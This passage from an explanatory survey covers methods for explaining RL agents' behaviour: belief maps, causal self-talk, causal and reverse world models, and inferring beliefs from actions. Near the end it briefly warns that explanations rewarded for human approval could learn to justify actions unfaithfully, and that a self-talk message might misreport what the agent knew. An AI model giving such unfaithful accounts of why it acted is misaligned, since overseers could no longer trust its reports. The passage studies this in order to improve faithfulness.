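Here $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in $s_{t+1}$, and $\mathbf{1}_{s_t,a_t}$ is a grid of zeros with a single 1 marking the visit to the current state-action pair. The rule is ordinary Q-learning with this grid in place of the reward.

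In the earlier environment with two equally good routes, action $a_0$ leads from $s_0$ to $s_1$ and earns nothing, and taking $a_0$ again from $s_1$ earns 2 and ends the episode. Suppose the agent always takes this route, with $\alpha = 0.5$, no discounting and all tables starting at zero.

| After episode | $Q(s_0,a_0)$ | $Q(s_1,a_0)$ | Expected visits to $(s_0,a_0)$ | Expected visits to $(s_1,a_0)$ |
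|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.75 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| many | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns come from $\mathbf{H}(s_0,a_0)$. In every row, the expected visits multiplied by the rewards add up to $Q(s_0,a_0)$. After the second episode, for example, $0.25 \times 2 = 0.5$. Yau and colleagues prove that this always holds if both tables start at zero and the reward depends only on the state and action.

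Unlike a rollout, the map shows how the routes were arranged when the agent learned. If they had been swapped, the agent would have the same values and rollouts, but its map would record a visit to $s_2$ instead of $s_1$.

The consistency result is limited because both agents' maps multiply out to 2, so either map would pass the check with either agent's values. The check also ignores every pair that earns no reward, so it would still pass if the entry for $(s_0,a_0)$ were 100. The map reflects the agent's training because the same experiences updated both tables in the same order, not because it passes the check.

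In blackjack, the map and a forward simulation can disagree. Yau and colleagues trained one agent well and another on a small, fixed set of stored experience, then looked at each agent's map for drawing a card on a hand worth 7 against a dealer's 5. The second agent's map puts too much weight on going bust (exceeding 21), and this agent stops drawing cards early. No single card can take a 7 past 21, so the expected busts must come from later draws. A simulation with the real rules would show the early stopping but not the exaggerated risk that led to it.

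A small sample can produce such an error. In this version of the game, drawing on a 14 with no high ace goes bust with probability 6/13, or 46 percent. If the stored experience contains ten such draws, seven or more will be busts about 12 percent of the time, and the agent will replay those busts repeatedly.

Yau and colleagues found another mismatch when the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart. The task is deterministic, so a simulation from the same start always shows the same path. But the agent saw only 162 coarse states, each covering many real positions that had led to different futures. Its map therefore spread over far more states than the simulated path. The map is a worse forecast than the simulation here, but better evidence of what the agent learned to expect.

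For an agent that stores its values in a table, the map also comes fairly close to explaining why it acted. The cautious blackjack player stops because its stored value for drawing is low, and the map splits that value into the contributions from wins and busts. But this split describes how training produced the value, and deleting the map would not change the agent's choice.

The guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because their weights start at random values instead of zero and a second network learns the map separately. Yau and colleagues still got useful, though somewhat blurrier, maps in a game where a taxi collects a passenger. They warn that such a map could lead people to attribute the wrong intention to an agent, and then to make a harmful correction or hold the wrong party accountable. The maps' size is also a problem. The taxi game has 500 states and six actions, so its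 value table has 3,000 entries and a full belief map has nine million.

### An agent that reads its own notes

An agent's self-description can support a claim about what made the agent act only if the description influences the action. In *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* (2022), Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz train an agent to meet this condition.

The agent is a standard model-free agent with a recurrent memory, and it moves through five rooms in a 3D environment. Each of the four outer rooms contains an identical duck with a hidden tag: "dax", "gavagai", "kleeg" or "plork". The agent receives an instruction such as "Collect a gavagai" and earns a reward for touching the right duck. It then returns to the middle room and gets a new instruction. The tags have a 10 percent chance of being shuffled each time, so the agent does best if it remembers where it found each one.

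The researchers train a small network, called a decoder, on the true locations of the tags so that it can read the memory and write a message about where they are. Like a probe, an ordinary decoder can show what the memory contains but not whether the agent uses it. They also tried feeding the message back to the agent, which made almost no difference. The message contains only information already in the memory, so the agent gains nothing by reading it. Some of the robot policies that could read their own generated video but made little use of it may have had a similar problem.

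The solution is to erase the memory now and then during training but leave the message:

$$m_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1}, z_t, m_0)$$

Here $f$ is the network that updates the memory, $x_{t+1}$ is the next observation, $z_t$ is the message and $m_0$ is the blank memory from the start of the episode. The agent then has to find the duck from its own note. Roy and colleagues compare three objectives for this situation:

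- The agent should earn as much reward as possible after the erasure.
- It should act as it would have acted with its memory intact.
- It should reconstruct the lost memory.

The researchers tested this by inserting a message that placed the requested tag in a random room and recording whether the agent went there next. With an ordinary decoder, the message can't affect the agent. When the message was only fed back as an input, the agent followed it slightly more often than chance. All three objectives made the agent follow the message much more often when it listed the location of every tag. When the message was a sentence about one tag, training for reward worked best, training for the same actions worked moderately well, and memory reconstruction either failed or disrupted the agent's learning.

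This is much better evidence than a rollout can give, but to make the inserted message affect the agent, the researchers also erased its memory. The result therefore shows that the message can steer an agent that remembers nothing. In ordinary play, the memory is intact and contains the same information, so the agent may be acting on its memory alone. Inserting a message that contradicts an intact memory would test this. Roy and colleagues list the full memory reset as a limitation and suggest going back to a more recent memory instead.

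The message may also have a non-literal meaning for the agent. Suppose the agent hasn't yet found the dax duck and writes "The dax is in the red room." After an erasure, this could work as an instruction to search the red room first. The agent would go there, so the message would pass the test, but it would misreport what the agent knew. *Explainability Via Causal Self-Talk* acknowledges that writing a faithful message and earning reward coincide in this task but may not in others. Training the agent to reproduce its normal actions is safer in this respect, because a message that only improves its play doesn't help it reproduce those actions.

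These messages also describe only the present. Roy and colleagues think the method could extend to goals and plans, given suitable training data. If an agent were trained in this way to write down its predicted route, someone could change the prediction and see whether the agent changed course, a test that a fitted model does not allow.

### One world model for training and explanation

Another option is to train the policy on a world model's predictions and then use the same model to explain the policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* does this with a deliberately sparse model. It uses statistical tests to determine which variables affect which others, and small networks to learn those effects. To explain an action, the system simulates the most likely next steps and traces the paths from that action to a reward. In a StarCraft II task that rewards new marines,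 one path runs from supply depots through barracks to marines.

Because the policy learns from simulated experience, it can learn the model's mistakes. In the StarCraft task, the learned graph has no arrow from the number of workers to the amount of money, although workers collect minerals in the real game. A policy that practises in this model has little reason to build workers. The paper attributes the missing arrow to too little exploration, so the policy probably affected the model too. A model fitted after training might have the same gap, but it couldn't have affected what the policy learned.

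Even so, the trained policy doesn't appear to use the model to choose actions. It also learned from many versions of the model, while the explanation uses only the last. The shared model therefore supports a forecast and gives some evidence of what the agent learned to expect, but it doesn't establish what made the agent act.

The paper's lunar lander example lacks even the connection through training, because the researchers fitted the causal model to an already trained policy, using 150,000 samples of its behaviour with some noise added. One variable records whether the lander has come to rest. The tests found nothing that affects it, which the researchers attribute to too few opportunities in the data. They then conclude that coming to rest was not an important consideration in the policy. This doesn't follow, because a lander that tried hard to come to rest but rarely managed it would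 produce the same result.

Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model to an agent trained with DreamerV3, a model-based method. The reverse model predicts the previous state from the next state and the action between them, and is trained on the agent's stored experience in reverse. When a user asks why the agent didn't take some other action, the system generates a picture of the state the agent should have been in to take it.

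This picture does depend on the policy, unlike the prediction of a forward model. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(s \mid s', a) \propto P(s' \mid s, a)\;\pi(a \mid s)\;d(s)$$

where $d(s)$ is how often the agent was in state $s$. States in which the agent tended to choose action $a$ are more likely to appear in the picture, though $\pi$ here is a mix of all the policies that contributed to the stored experience.

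The picture still doesn't distinguish features the policy depends on from features that were always present in training. In the corridor, the coin was always at cell 7 during training, so a reverse model would draw it there even for policy B, which steps right wherever the coin is. Showing the generated state to the policy and checking whether it takes the desired action would help, but Singh and colleagues report no such test.

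The researchers tested the generated pictures on 70 people, who watched an agent fail to make coffee in a small game world and had to work out what had gone wrong. In each of four scenarios, they had removed, moved or blocked an object. People who saw the pictures identified the object and the change 65 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those who saw only the video and snapshots. Random guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time.

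This is a large improvement, but the researchers had deliberately trained each agent in a world that never changed. The pictures could have helped just by showing the original layout. A saved image from training might have worked as well, but the control group did not have one.

A DreamerV3 agent uses part of its world model when it acts. The model's encoder and memory compute a compact state from the images so far, and another network uses that state to pick an action. Changing the encoder could therefore change the action. The agent never uses the reverse model, and in the standard design it also doesn't roll the world model forward to compare futures before acting.

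### Inferring expectations from actions

If nobody can retrain the agent, one can still look for beliefs that would make its behaviour sensible. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) developed a method for doing this with people who control machines badly. They assume that a person's actions are nearly optimal for the world as that person imagines it, and search for that world.

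The person chooses better actions more often, according to

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

where $V(s') = \log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}$ is the value of the next state. The researchers know the reward $R$ and adjust the imagined dynamics $T$ until the observed actions become as probable as possible. Unlike an ordinary world model, this one learns from which actions the person chose, so it depends on the policy, and it can be wrong about the real world on purpose.

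In one simulation, a user steered a point towards a target as if inertia didn't exist, and kept overshooting or leaving the screen. The method correctly recovered this mistaken belief. Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game where the goal is to land a spacecraft between two flags. The inferred dynamics were slower than the real game, as if players underestimated how fast things would happen. The researchers used the inferred dynamics to translate each command into the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less.

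This success doesn't prove that the players held the inferred belief. The assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might have helped players whatever they believed. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know the real dynamics but be unable to plan with them quickly enough.

Several imagined worlds can also explain the same actions. If the researchers observe only one task, a model in which every action leads straight to the target fits anything the person does. Reddy and colleagues reduced this problem by observing several tasks with different known goals, and sometimes by restricting the model to states that the real actions could reach. They had to keep the models simple, with at most seven parameters for continuous tasks.

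The method's assumptions about goals and rationality are risky for trained policies. Suppose researchers see policy B step right from cell 4 both when the coin is at cell 7 and when it is at cell 2, and they assume that the policy wants the coin. Both steps would make sense if the corridor were a ring, with cell 1 after cell 7, and steps to the left didn't work. The method could then attribute a belief in a ring-shaped corridor to a policy that only ever steps right. The inferred model supports a claim about what the agent expects if the assumptions are true. Otherwise, the method rationalizes the agent's actions by searching for a world in which they would be rational.

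### Access, performance and persuasion

Belief maps, self-talk and shared models all require access to training, which a company that buys a finished robot policy usually doesn't have. The company might be able to fine-tune the policy to describe itself, an option Roy and colleagues mention, but the explanation would then be about the fine-tuned policy. It would be little help to an investigator who wants to know why the original policy crashed.

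The loss of performance was small in these experiments. Belief maps don't change what the agent learns, and the self-talk agents received about as much reward as the others. On four tasks, policies trained with the sparse causal model did nearly as well as those trained with dense models. But all these tasks were simple or had been simplified. The StarCraft interface provides hundreds of variables, and the researchers reduced them to six. The causal model paper also proves that a sparser graph makes predictions less accurate.

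A more serious danger is that developers will reward explanations for sounding good. None of these four methods trains on human approval, but developers could easily add it. In the coffee study, people who saw the generated pictures reported more satisfaction and trust, although the agents they watched were deliberately brittle and failed in every scenario. If developers trained the reverse model on such ratings, it could learn to draw worlds that appear to justify the policy's action, whether or not the policy would act differently in them. Rewarding consistency has a similar weakness, since a driving policy can learn to write text that matches its path without using the text to choose that path.

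Developers could instead reward explanations that help an observer predict what the agent will do. Mayne, Kang and colleagues, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this with language models and found that the models' explanations of themselves consistently helped. Earning this reward through style alone is harder, because the agent's behaviour can prove the prediction wrong. But the reward depends heavily on which situations the observer has to predict. On levels with the coin at the end, "it wants the coin" predicts the CoinRun agent's behaviour very well, so a developer would have to move the coin before a better explanation could earn a higher reward.
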